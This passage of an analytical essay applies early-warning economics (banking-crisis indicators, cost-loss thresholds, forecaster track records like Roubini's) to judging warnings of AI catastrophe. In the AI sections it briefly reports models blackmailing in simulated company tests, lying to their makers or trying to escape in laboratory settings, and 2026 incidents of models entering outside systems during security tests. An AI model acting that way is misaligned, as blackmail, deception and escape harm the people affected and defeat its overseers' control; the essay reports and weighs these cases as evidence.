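Fixed thresholds may also forecast better, but the evidence for this is weaker, so stability is the stronger reason to use them. On new data they were more useful on average, but in the simulations they did better only slightly more than half the time, and the difference was usually not statistically significant.

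Using a fixed threshold still requires an accurate probability. Holopainen and Sarlin point out that an estimated probability can cross a threshold through sampling error alone, and propose testing whether the gap between the two is statistically significant. However, a policymaker who waits for significance is in effect using a higher threshold, and so giving missed crises less weight than their own μ implies.

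The formula 1 − μ uses no data about past crises, so it is one of the few results here that applies unchanged to AI catastrophe. The probability compared with this threshold does not carry over as easily, and the next section discusses the doubts about it.

### When the signal has to come

A correct signal can come too late to help, or so early that nobody acts on it. Drehmann and Juselius ask for a signal at least one year before a crisis, because data arrive late, officials like to watch a trend before responding, and banks, which must build up a capital buffer in good times, get a year to comply when regulators raise it. They also set a limit of five years, because booms are popular and a measure taken long before any visible trouble attracts criticism that can weaken it.

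They add that a signal should persist, since an indicator that keeps switching on and off is hard to interpret. They tested indicators on 27 economies with 25 crises, and two stood out. The credit-to-GDP gap, which measures how far total credit, relative to the size of the economy, has risen above its long-run trend, performed well even five years ahead. The debt service ratio, the share of income that goes on interest and repayments, was extremely accurate in the last four quarters before a crisis but got steadily worse at longer horizons. The final paper, Drehmann and Juselius's *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013), reports the same difference between long and short horizons. A government that needs two years to act should therefore prefer the credit gap, even though the debt service ratio is better just before a crisis.

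### The R-zone

Several officials who handled the 2008 crisis have said that nobody can forecast such events. Timothy Geithner, a former US Treasury Secretary, wrote that financial crises "cannot be reliably anticipated or preempted". *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) tested that view on data from 42 countries from 1950 to 2016, a sample that included 50 crises.

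Credit growth alone was a weak predictor of crises. An increase of one standard deviation in private debt relative to GDP over three years went with a rise of only 5.3 percentage points in the chance of a crisis in the next three years. Fast credit growth combined with fast-rising asset prices was a much better predictor. Greenwood and colleagues call this combination the red zone, or R-zone. A country is in the business R-zone when its three-year growth in business debt is in the top fifth of all country-years (more than about 9 percentage points of GDP) and its share-price growth is in the top third (more than about 30 percent after inflation). The household R-zone uses household debt and house prices in the same way.

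A crisis began within three years of 34 of the 75 country-years in the business R-zone, or 45.3 percent, compared with about 7 percent in normal times, when neither credit nor asset prices were growing fast. The danger builds slowly, with only a 13 percent chance of a crisis within one year of a business R-zone signal. When a signal did precede a crisis, it first appeared 2.9 years earlier on average.

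The next table shows the hit rate and false alarms for different versions of the rule. The hit rate is the share of crises with a signal in at least one of the three years before.

| Rule | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both R-zones at once | 15.9% | 2.9% | 78.9% |
| Business R-zone | 40.0% | 10.8% | 45.3% |
| Household R-zone | 47.7% | 15.6% | 36.8% |
| Either R-zone | 64.0% | 21.3% | 35.9% |
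| Business rule, loosened to catch 80% | 80.0% | 47.8% | 21.4% |

The business R-zone preceded only 20 of the 50 crises. Loosening its cutoffs enough to catch 80 percent of the crises makes nearly four in five of its signals false alarms. The first rule in the table has the best noise-to-signal ratio, 0.18, but it misses 84 percent of crises.

Some of the missed crises fell just short of the threshold. A looser "yellow zone" in both sectors catches 41 of the 50 crises instead of 32. Seven of the remaining nine, such as Japan's in 1997 and 2001, came soon after an earlier crisis, before credit and asset prices had time to boom again.

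The 75 country-years overlap, much as Berg and Pattillo's months did. Denmark's 2008 crisis counts as three successes in the precision column, one for each year from 2005 to 2007, and many other countries boomed and crashed at the same time. When Greenwood and colleagues allowed for both kinds of overlap, the test statistic for the business R-zone fell from 5.6 to 3.1, still well beyond what chance would usually produce.

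Another worry is that they chose their rule knowing how history turned out. To check this, they computed the cutoffs only from data available at each date, ended the sample before 2008, and used other lists of crises. The results were similar each time. In 2002, Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe had already published the idea that credit and asset prices together predict banking crises, so 2008 was a fair test of it.

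The United States was in the household R-zone from 2002 to 2006, and its crisis began in 2007. Under the three-year rule, the signals of 2002 and 2003 count as false alarms. An economist who warned of a crisis every year from 2002 would have looked wrong for five years, even though the boom did end in one.

### What acting costs

A probability of 45 percent sounds high enough to act on, but whether it is depends on the action. Let L be the loss from a crisis, C the cost of acting, and e the share of the loss that acting prevents. Without action the expected loss is pL. With action it is C + (1 − e)pL, because the cost falls due whether or not the crisis comes. Acting is better when

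$$p>\frac{C}{eL}$$

Drehmann and Juselius use the same comparison, which also explains where μ comes from. A false alarm wastes C, and a missed crisis loses eL − C, the saving that action would have brought. Dividing both by their sum, eL, gives a weight of C/(eL) on false alarms and 1 − C/(eL) on missed crises. The second weight is μ, so the threshold 1 − μ equals C/(eL), the threshold in the cost-loss rule.

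Suppose that a measure costs 0.5 percent of GDP, a crisis would cost 10 percent, and the measure prevents half of the damage. The threshold is 0.5/(0.5 × 10), or 10 percent. If the measure prevents only a tenth of the damage, the threshold rises to 50 percent. People usually argue about p, the probability of a crisis, but doubts about e, the share of the damage the measure prevents, can weaken the case for acting just as much.

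Greenwood and colleagues do a similar calculation with realistic figures. They assume a crisis costs 150 percent of a year's GDP, counting output lost in later years. Their example of forceful early action is a large rise in banks' capital requirements, which they suppose makes a crisis 30 percent less severe and costs 1 percent of GDP for two years if no crisis was coming. Under these assumptions, a government should choose a threshold at which it would catch 68 percent of crises, and they conclude that it should act once the chance of a crisis within three years rises above 31 percent. Entering either R-zone would be enough to justify action.

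The 31 percent is too high to serve as a trigger. It is the average precision of all the signals at that threshold, and the weakest of them carry a lower probability. Under the cost-loss rule, the break-even probability for those signals is 2/(0.3 × 150), or about 4 percent. The comparison is rough because their model uses yearly risks and the 31 percent covers three years. Still, if their cost figures are right, the case for acting early is stronger than they say, and comes close to justifying permanently higher capital requirements.

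They conclude that only an extreme view of the costs can justify doing nothing. A government should choose a threshold that catches less than a tenth of crises only if it believes that the same action, which costs 2 percent of GDP, would make a crisis just 2.2 percent less severe.

The weak point is e. Greenwood and colleagues say that no rigorous estimates exist of the benefit of acting relative to its cost. They find that the economy grew about normally after false alarms, with differences over three years of +1.3 percent for the business R-zone and −0.9 percent for the household one, neither distinguishable from zero. They take this as a hint that false alarms do little damage. But it mostly shows that a boom without a crisis does little harm, while the relevant cost is the growth a government gives up by acting against such a boom. Opponents of using interest rates for this purpose can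 accept all the R-zone results, because they argue that higher rates are certain to raise unemployment and would reduce the chance or severity of a crisis by too little to justify that.

Under this rule, one warning can also justify some measures but not others. Greenwood and colleagues suggest mild steps in the yellow zone and stronger ones in the red zone. For AI, suppose a catastrophe would cost a full year's GDP. Independent testing that costs 0.01 percent of GDP and prevents 5 percent of the damage is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.2 percent. A halt that costs 5 percent of GDP and prevents 30 percent of the damage is worthwhile only above about 17 percent. These numbers are invented, but the two thresholds would remain far apart even if the numbers changed considerably.

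### When the loss is extinction

The rule stops being much help as L grows. If acting costs 0.5 percent of GDP and prevents half of the damage, the threshold is 10 percent for a loss of 10 percent of GDP, 1 percent for a loss of one year's GDP, and 0.01 percent for a loss of a hundred years' GDP. If the loss is infinite, the threshold is zero and every warning passes, including those based on guesses.

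If we acted on every catastrophe warning with a probability above zero, we would also have to act on contradictory ones. One person can warn that advanced AI will kill everyone, and another that everyone will die in a pandemic that advanced AI could have stopped. Both probabilities are above zero, so we would have to both build the technology and halt it.

The way out is to count what the action does to the risk in both directions. Let r be the amount by which a measure lowers the probability of catastrophe and s the amount by which the same measure raises it by some other route. A halt in one country, for instance, might move development to less careful companies elsewhere. The measure is worthwhile when

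$$(r-s)\,L>C$$

When L is enormous, C hardly matters, and the decision depends on whether r is larger than s. Suppose the risk is 1 percent and a measure removes a tenth of it, so r is 0.1 percentage points. If the measure also adds 0.2 points by another route, so s is 0.2, it raises the total risk, and a larger L makes it worse. A credible warning about extinction therefore doesn't settle what to do, and anyone who proposes a measure has to show that it lowers the risk on balance.

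Money and attention are also limited, so it makes sense to rank the measures that pass by r − s per unit of cost. L does not affect this ranking.

L is also not infinite for most purposes. One argument makes L gigantic by counting everyone who might live in the future. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley conclude that democratic governments can't base policy on this argument because it would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify governments spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

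### Jones's estimates for AI

The Stanford economist Charles Jones does a calculation of that ordinary kind in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. By the same reasoning, the loss from everyone's death is more than a hundred years' GDP, without counting anyone not yet born.

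If the risk would materialise over the next two decades, $100,000 comes to $5,000 a year, a little over 5 percent of GDP per person. Jones concludes that spending 5 percent of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how effective the spending is. In his full model, most scenarios justify spending at least 1 percent a year even if future generations are given no weight.

His other comparison is with Covid-19. The United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of GDP, through reduced economic activity, to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent, and many experts put the risk from AI over the next decade at least that high. The comparison shows that a rich country will give up a lot of output to avoid a risk of this size. It is a weaker guide to AI spending, because people in 2020 were reacting to deaths they could count, and some of the lost activity was not a deliberate safety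 measure.

Critics can dispute either p or e. For p, Jones relies on what an article in DT Next calls "guesstimates" of how likely AI is to wipe out humanity, and he says the question first struck him as "too open-ended to be usefully addressed by standard economics". But the loss is so large that the case for some spending holds even if p is far off. Halving a risk of 0.1 percent would still be worth $5,000 per person.

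The objection about e is harder to answer. *Preventing the Terminator Scenario*, a newsletter post about Jones's results, reports that under one set of assumptions the best level of spending is about four times the US defence budget if the money halves the risk, but 5.9 percent of GDP if it removes only a fifth. Even a one-fifth reduction is a large effect to assume, since no one has measured how much risk any given sum removes. If the US spent 1 percent of its GDP, roughly $300 billion a year, the first few billion would probably reduce the risk far more than the last few.

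The calculation also doesn't show what slowing AI down would be worth, because a slowdown gives up growth. In earlier work, Jones asked how much extinction risk people should accept in return for very fast growth from AI. An online commentary on that work, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, adds two possibilities to the model, a pause for safety research and growth from sources other than AI. Both weaken the case for accepting a high risk, because a society that can wait or grow in other ways gives up less by being careful.

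## Judging warnings of something that has never happened

The cost-loss rule requires a probability, which economists estimate by counting past crises. No single country has had enough banking crises for this, so they pool data from many countries, as Greenwood and colleagues did to test the R-zone. Researchers can't do the same for AI catastrophes because none has happened.

When a catastrophe has never happened, half of the two-by-two table of warnings and outcomes is blank. There are no correct signals and no missed crises, so a warner's hit rate is zero divided by zero. We can still count false alarms once the period a warning covers has ended, but the likelihood ratio needs both rates, so we can't calculate it. A careful researcher and a crank who both warned every year have the same record.

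Economists also had to compile their lists of crises. Greenwood and colleagues compare three. The chance that a crisis starts in a given country in a given year is 4.0 percent on the list by Baron, Verner and Xiong, 3.6 percent on Reinhart and Rogoff's, and 2.6 percent on Jordà, Schularick and Taylor's. Part of the gap arises because the lists cover different countries and years. On the 858 country-years that all three cover, the figures are 3.5, 3.0 and 2.8 percent.

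The remaining differences between the lists of crises come from judgment. Baron and colleagues count a crisis when bank shares fall more than 30 percent and bank failures are widespread, or when there is a banking panic, while the older lists rely on written accounts of runs, failures and bailouts. Reinhart and Rogoff include British crises starting in 1984 and 1995 that the other two lists leave out. The lists also disagree on whether Europe's troubles of 2008 and 2010–11 were one crisis or two.

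These disputes are mild, since the highest base rate is only about 50% higher than the lowest. They are also much easier to settle before an event than after it. Anyone who wants AI warnings to be scored eventually could say now how many deaths, or how much lasting damage, would count as a catastrophe.

### What quiet years show

What we do have is a stretch of time in which nothing happened. Every claim about the risk implies some chance of such a quiet stretch. A claim of no risk makes it certain. Compared with that claim, a quiet period changes the odds of a warning like this:

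$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times(1-\text{claimed probability of the event by now})$$

The table applies the formula to ten quiet years, for a listener who began by thinking the warning and "no risk" equally likely.

| Claimed risk | Chance of ten quiet years if the claim is right | Listener's belief in the claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 0.99 | 50% |
| 1% a year | 0.90 | 47% |
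| 5% a year | 0.60 | 37% |
| 50% within the ten years | 0.50 | 33% |
| 90% within the ten years | 0.10 | 9% |

Ten quiet years nearly discredit the forecast of 90 percent but barely weaken the claim of 1 percent a year. It would take about 230 quiet years to cut the odds of the second claim as much as ten years cut the odds of the first. "They have been saying this for years" is a good reply to someone who was nearly certain and gave a date that has passed, but a poor one to someone who said 10 percent. It is also a poor defence of the view that the risk is negligible, because ten quiet years barely distinguish a risk of 1 percent a year from one of 0.01 percent.

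Before a warning's deadline, a quiet period can lower the chance that the event will happen at all while raising the chance that it will happen the next day. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, gives the example of someone who is 99 percent sure that an event will happen within 1,000 days and thinks each day equally likely. One quiet day barely changes that confidence, but 990 quiet days reduce it to about 50 percent. Over the same period, the chance that the event comes the next day rises from about 0.1 percent to about 5 percent, because the remaining probability is spread over only ten days. A warner who says "I am less sure than I was, but more worried about this week" may sound evasive, but the arithmetic can support that statement until the 1,000 days are over.

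The example assumes that danger depends on the date. In Alexander's own example, a doctor warns that 100 mg of a drug might be unsafe, then 250 mg, then 500 mg, and each time the patients take it and are fine. They stop listening, take 1,000 mg and die. Alexander concludes that "maybe this thing that will happen eventually will happen now" does not count as a failed prediction. I think that goes slightly too far, since each safe dose rules out some possibilities and so makes it a little more likely that the drug is harmless at any dose. But the smaller doses are much weaker evidence that 1,000 mg is safe than the same number of safe 1,000 mg doses would be.

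AI systems get more capable every year, so quiet years resemble the smaller doses. A quiet decade with weak systems is little evidence about what strong ones will do. A commenter on Alexander's post adds that it isn't obvious how to measure the dose for AI, and suggests time, computing power or the amount of training data. This lets people who warn of catastrophe keep saying that the dangerous level lies just ahead, unless they name that level in advance.

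### Survivors see only false alarms

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) reviews a series of popular predictions that technology would destroy civilization, including nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming. It notes that civilization is still here and describes fear of AI as the latest in the series. A forum post, *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, replies that nobody is left to record a correct prediction of extinction. Survivors will see only false alarms however good the warners are, so "doomsday preachers may be great at their job".

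The reply applies only to extinction or something close to it, so it doesn't cover everything on Palladium's list. Mass starvation or a war over resources would have left plenty of people to write about it, so those forecasts were fairly tested. The same goes for forecasts of an AI catastrophe that kills millions.

The statistical version comes from Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, who wrote mainly about asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. In their simplest model a catastrophe happens in some past period with probability P, and humanity survives it with probability Q. Among the worlds that still have people in them, the share with a catastrophe in their past is

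$$\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}$$

If a catastrophe has a 50 percent chance of happening and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving it, then 1 in 11 of the histories in which humanity survives, or about 9 percent, include the catastrophe. Survivors who estimated the risk from their own history would therefore put it at 9 percent, too low by a factor of 5.5. That factor grows without limit as the chance of survival falls towards zero. For events that would certainly wipe us out, Ćirković and colleagues say, we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

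If so, the table of quiet years can't be used to judge warnings of extinction. Our survival would not count against even an estimate of 90 percent a year, because survivors would see a past without extinction whatever the risk had been.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the 1 in 11 figure but rejects the conclusion drawn from it. The calculation starts from a known risk and works out what survivors will see, whereas we know what we see and want to find the risk. We also know that humanity has survived, which is much more likely if the risk is low.

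An invented example shows the two effects working in opposite directions. A supervolcano erupts in each period with a probability of 1/2 in a dangerous world and 1/11 in a safer one, and each eruption has a 90 percent chance of killing everyone. We look back over 11 periods and find one eruption. Among survivors, 39 percent in the dangerous world would see such a record, compared with 10 percent in the safer one. This favours the dangerous world by a factor of 3.9, and it is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues point to. But the chance of surviving all 11 periods is 39 percent in the safer world and only 0.14 percent in the dangerous one, which favours the safer world by a factor of about 281. Together, the two effects favour the safer world by a factor of 72. The factor would be the same for a coin with a 1/2 or 1/11 chance of heads that came up heads once in 11 tosses, where survival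 plays no part.

Thomas makes the point without numbers by adding an observer on Mars who, unlike someone on Earth, would live to see volcanoes cause an extinction on Earth. Both know how many eruptions Earth has had and that people still live there, so they have the same evidence about volcanoes and should make the same estimate, even though the person on Earth could never have observed an extinction. Toby Crisford had already argued against the selection effect in *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022), using a comparison in which nobody's existence is at stake.

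Some of the dispute is about how to reason from one's own existence, and philosophers disagree about this. One approach treats you as a random pick from all the people who ever exist. Another also gives extra weight to possible worlds that contain more people. In the discussion under Rose's forum post about the paper (2024), a commenter named Trammell tried both on a world that lasts at most two years, with an annual extinction risk of either 1/2 or 1/10, each equally likely at the start. For someone alive in the second year, both approaches give a 5/14 (36 percent) chance that the risk is the higher one. Ordinary updating on having survived the first year gives the same figure.

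Lukas Finnveden then pointed out that the agreement breaks down if there are two inhabited planets. The first school's estimate becomes 38.5 percent, while the second's remains 35.7. Trammell replied that this gap comes from a separate puzzle, the doomsday argument, which leads the first school to consider worlds with few people more likely from the outset. Finnveden largely agreed, but left open whether an unusual choice of whom to count as an observer could bring the selection effect back. Nobody in the discussion defended such a choice. Thomas seems to me to have the better argument, and even Finnveden's figures would hardly change the table. Quiet years do count against warnings of extinction, but only by the small amounts in the table when the claimed risk is low.

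Years of survival are evidence only about the risks people faced during those years. Thomas describes a calculation by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in which our species' 200,000 years of survival support a natural extinction rate of 1 in 100 million a year about a million times more strongly than a rate of 1 in 14,000. AI existed in almost none of those years, so they are little evidence about the risk from AI.

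### Are the probabilities good enough for policy?

Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about modest risks, so any estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI has to rest on something else. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that no other basis is adequate. In their view, a government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability must be able to justify that probability to people who doubt it, and they see no way to do so for this risk.

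Insurers justify their risk estimates with past cases, such as accidents among similar drivers. This method needs a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to the one being predicted. Forecasters have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is relevant to whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

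A good theory can substitute for past cases. No asteroid has ever caused human extinction, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to larger ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would throw up enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. There is no equivalent theory for AI. The closest substitute is to guess how much computing power a human-level system would need by comparing it with the brain, but that gives no information about whether people would stay in control.

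That leaves estimates based on personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a late-2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and forecasters with strong records to estimate the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 and try to persuade each other. The median estimate was 3 percent among the AI experts and 0.38 percent among the forecasters. A quarter of the experts said 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the forecasters gave figures too close to zero to read off the chart. Few participants changed their minds, despite months of argument and cash incentives. Larger surveys have the same weakness. Davila Montenegro says the answers to one survey of 2,778 AI researchers show serious concern and disagreement, not a measured rate.

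Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even the best record on other questions cannot show whether a forecaster overestimates rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one never gives a figure below 1 percent. Telling the two apart by their scores would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

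These numbers are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, and luck in which questions each one gets hides the small difference between them. If both answer the same questions, most of that luck cancels, and a rough calculation under the first rule gives about 100,000 questions, or about a thousand if every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1 percent. Larger errors take fewer questions to detect. Someone who puts 1 percent on each of 300 unrelated one-in-a-million events expects about three of them to happen and will almost certainly see none. So we can detect overestimation of rare events by asking about enough of them. This doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection, that skill at forecasting other rare events may not carry over to AI.

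They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Under the usual scoring rule, the penalty for putting zero on something that happens is unlimited, so an unsure forecaster does best to lean towards the top of the range. I find the argument about who enters these fields convincing, but the scoring argument confuses the middle of a forecaster's range with its average. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk lies between 0.01 and 10 percent and treats each order of magnitude as equally likely. The middle of that range is about 0.3 percent and the average is about 1.4 percent. Reporting the average gives the best expected score. It is also the right number for the cost-loss rule, because most of the expected harm lies at the high end.

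Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk, and should choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that policies should hold up whether the risk turns out to be high or low. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom, so they do not discuss why forecasters might underestimate the risk. That is a defensible rule for deciding who has to justify a law, but it does not help estimate the danger.

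A government that does nothing is also acting on a probability, because it is assuming that the risk is too low to justify action. A rough estimate can be enough to decide. If we know only that the risk lies between the two medians, 0.38 and 3 percent, then a measure worth taking at any risk above 0.1 percent is justified, and one worth taking only above 10 percent is not. The unreliability of the estimates matters when the threshold falls between the medians.

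Another reader of the essay pointed out that AI risk has no baseline that leaves out efforts to prevent it, a problem that better forecasting would not solve. An astronomer can state the risk from an asteroid assuming nobody tries to deflect it. But AI companies make their systems controllable as part of making them useful, and it is unclear how much of that work forecasters assume when they give a figure like "3 percent". Policymakers need to know how much a given measure would change the risk, which cannot be read from any of the tournament's headline figures.

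### Precursors as a substitute test

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones because milestones come often enough to score. Smaller accidents might help test forecasts of catastrophe in the same way, much as small asteroid impacts do for large ones. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent a year and expects about ten serious AI accidents for every catastrophe. That implies roughly a 10 percent chance of a serious accident each year. Ten years without a serious accident would then lower the odds that the warning is right to 0.35 times their earlier value, while ten years without a catastrophe would lower them only to 0.90 times that value.

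If an accident does occur, its weight as evidence depends on how often such accidents would happen anyway. If sceptics expect ordinary software failures to cause one in 5 percent of years, a single accident only doubles the odds that the warner is right. Laboratory results need the same treatment. Davila Montenegro describes Anthropic's 2025 tests of 16 models in simulated companies, where some models resorted to blackmail. The testers had deliberately closed off the harmless options, so the tests showed a possible mechanism but not how often it would operate in real use.

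All of this assumes that accidents come before catastrophes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue for a halt to frontier AI development, doubt that there will be clear accidents first. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. According to their argument, a weak system fails in ways that people can explain away, and a superintelligent one would not make a clumsy attempt that leaves people time to shut it down. Any disaster we survive would therefore come from a weaker AI, and companies could blame the criminal who misused it or argue that smarter AI would have prevented it.

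They recall that around 2010 people sometimes argued that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its makers or tried to escape. Models have since done both in laboratory settings, and they describe the response as "a collective shrug". They concede that the attempts were infrequent, that the set-ups were contrived and that the models may have been playing a role. Yudkowsky argued in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) that people hold back from reacting to danger mostly because they fear looking foolish. An alarm that everyone recognises removes that fear, but AI has no such alarm. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* adds that many people once proposed winning at chess or Go, or passing for human in conversation, as the sign that human-level AI was near. AI systems have done all of these without any general agreement that the alarm had gone off.

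The opposing view is that danger grows in steps small enough to learn from. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten argues that people with many AI systems of one size, measured in computing power, can probably stop a rogue system ten times larger, provided they have practiced stopping rogue systems of their own size. On this view, accidents should get gradually worse as systems grow stronger, with far more small accidents than large ones, and developers should find and fix the causes. A jump from trivial incidents to a very large one would count against this view because it would show that the steps are not small. Many years of powerful AI in wide use with no serious accidents would also count against it, since developers would have had nothing to learn from, but would be good evidence that the danger is lower than the view's holders thought.

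It is harder to say what would count against Yudkowsky and Soares. They expect no clear warning, so their view fits both an absence of accidents and a series of ambiguous ones. Neither outcome is therefore evidence for their position, and they need to argue for it from how AI systems work. An accident in which a system plainly acted against its operators, and which experts of all camps read the same way, would still count against their claim that warnings will be unclear. They also say that AI developers cannot trace a failure to its source the way NASA's engineers did after the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts. The engineers identified the probable cause as damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, in a cabin filled with pure oxygen. AI companies instead retrain the model until the bad behaviour becomes rare. If a company could find the mechanism behind a failure, remove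 it, and correctly predict which other failures would disappear with it, that comparison would no longer hold.

The same question applies to the 2026 incidents in which AI models entered outside companies' systems during security tests. Both views allow for such incidents, and their severity doesn't help distinguish between the views. To do that, we would need to know whether the developers found out why the incidents happened and whether the next, more capable models stopped doing it.

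## Track records of people who repeatedly warned of financial crises

No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can have a record of correctly warning of one. People who warn of financial crises and recessions do have records, but those records are easy to misread.

The standard joke used to dismiss repeat warners comes from the economist Paul Samuelson, and O'Toole (2017), in *stock market saying?*, traced it to Newsweek of 19 September 1966. *Wall Street indexes predicted nine out of the last five recessions* records that Samuelson was answering commentators who said falls in share prices had predicted four of the last five recessions. He called that an understatement, because the market had predicted nine of the last five.

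People dismiss repeat warners by quoting Paul Samuelson's joke that Wall Street indexes predicted nine of the last five recessions, but the record it describes is fairly good. Suppose share prices correctly signaled four of the five recessions, as the commentators Samuelson was mocking claimed, and the record covers 20 years, 5 of them with a recession. The other five signals were then false alarms in 15 years without a recession. That is a hit rate of 80 percent, a false-alarm rate of 33 percent and a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.42, better than almost every indicator of banking crises that Reinhart and colleagues tested. A signal would raise the chance of a recession from 25 to 44 percent.

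### What one famous hit is worth

Someone who predicts a crisis every year will be right eventually. If crises start in 4 percent of years, as they do on the longest of the three lists in the last section, a country has a 64 percent chance of at least one in 25 years. With enough people guessing, some will also be right by chance. If 1,000 commentators each predict a crisis in a randomly chosen 10 percent of years, about 100 will predict the next crisis, and about 10 of those will also predict the one after it. Bezemer (2009), in *No One Saw This Coming*, calls this the "stopped clock syndrome", and City AM's *Ignore the cranks* uses the same point to dismiss people who say they foresaw the 2008 crisis.

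Calling a crisis correctly is still some evidence of skill. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 commentators are skilled and call 60 percent of crises, while the other 950 guess and call 10 percent. After a crisis, 30 skilled commentators and 95 guessers will have called it, so the chance that any one of them is skilled has risen from 5 to 24 percent. To judge their skill more accurately, we need their other forecasts, which most people have forgotten by then.

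Forgetting them also changes what forecasters have reason to say. Under a common scoring rule, a forecaster who gives an event probability $p$ scores $\log p$ if it happens and $\log(1-p)$ if it doesn't. If the true probability is $b$, the expected score is

$$b\log p+(1-b)\log(1-p)$$

which is highest at $p=b$, so honesty pays. If the public checks forecasts only after a disaster, the second term drops out and the best answer is always $p=1$. Lerch and colleagues named this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015). According to *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023), exaggerating is also safe, because nobody examines the forecast as long as the disaster stays away.

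### Are people who call extreme events good forecasters?

In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang concluded from a formal model, two laboratory experiments and professional forecasts from the Wall Street Journal that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, their reason is that extreme outcomes are rare, so people who weigh all the information seldom predict them, while people who overreact to a signal predict them more often.

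In a simple example, two forecasters try to estimate a quantity that varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and their readings have errors of the same size. The best forecast is half the reading, because a surprising reading is probably partly error. One forecaster reports that half, while the other overreacts and reports the whole reading. When the true value is 2.5, the overreactor forecasts more than 2 in 69 percent of cases, compared with 7 percent for the careful forecaster. But the overreactor's average squared error is twice as large, so rewarding people for predicting extreme events will mostly reward the worse forecaster.

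According to a hostile review on the investors' site Daily Speculations, the Wall Street Journal forecasts ran from mid-2002 to mid-2005, and "extreme" meant more than 20 percent away from the forecasters' average. Forecasters who succeeded more often at extreme calls tended to have larger average errors. The correlation was 0.53, so success at these calls accounted for about 28 percent of the differences in accuracy. The reviewer objects that the link is partly automatic. That seems right, since most outcomes land near the average forecast, and anyone who often forecasts far from it will usually be further off.

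The finding doesn't carry over easily to warnings of disaster. The United States had no recession between mid-2002 and mid-2005, so the extreme events were unusual values of ordinary economic figures. The average error also treats all mistakes of the same size alike, but someone who fears a missed crisis far more than a false alarm might rightly prefer the overreactor's warnings. In the example, both forecasters have the same information, so a listener who knows that one of them doubles everything can halve that person's forecasts and lose nothing. Denrell and Fang therefore give a good reason not to trust someone because of one bold call, but a poor reason to ignore everyone who makes them.

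### Roubini and Schiff

Nouriel Roubini, an economist at New York University, is the best-known person to have warned of the 2008 crisis, and he has made enough dated statements for us to check some.

Roubini's warnings started with a miss. In February 2005, he and Brad Setser saw a "meaningful risk" that foreign central banks would, before the end of 2006, stop lending enough to finance the US trade deficit (Roubini and Setser, 2005, *Will the Bretton Woods 2 Regime Unravel Soon?*). If that happened, they expected the dollar to fall, US interest rates to jump, and house and share prices to drop. The central banks kept lending, and in late 2006 Setser called the warning "at best premature" in *Wrong about 2006. Right about 2007?*.

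Roubini made his famous recession prediction at the IMF on 7 September 2006. According to the transcript in Unassuming Economist's *The Return of Dr. Doom*, he saw "a recession coming by next year", gave it a "very high likelihood" and named housing as the cause. In *Revisiting Predictions Made a Year Ago*, Roubini (2007) wrote that he had expected the recession by the second quarter of 2007. It began that December, so he was a few months early about the date, but he was right about the cause when most forecasters expected a mild housing slump.

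Even then he underestimated the crisis. According to an IMF summary (2007), in September 2007 he expected a US recession and a fall in house prices of at least 15 to 20 percent, but no global recession. Ahir and Loungani report in *There Will Be Growth in the Spring* that nearly 50 countries were in recession in 2009.

Roubini's record got worse from October 2008. Kling (2011) quotes a list of his misses collected by the journalist Joe Keohane. In October 2008 Roubini said governments would have to close the markets for a week or two, which didn't happen. In January 2009 he said oil would stay below $40 all year, but it ended the year near $80. In March 2009 he said the S&P 500 share index would fall below 600 that year, but it closed above 1,115. In January 2012 he said Greece would probably leave the euro within 12 months and put the chance of the eurozone breaking up within three to five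 years at 50 percent, according to Bloomberg's *Roubini Says Eurozone ‘Wreck’ May Force Greece Out in Year* (2012). No country, including Greece, has left the euro.

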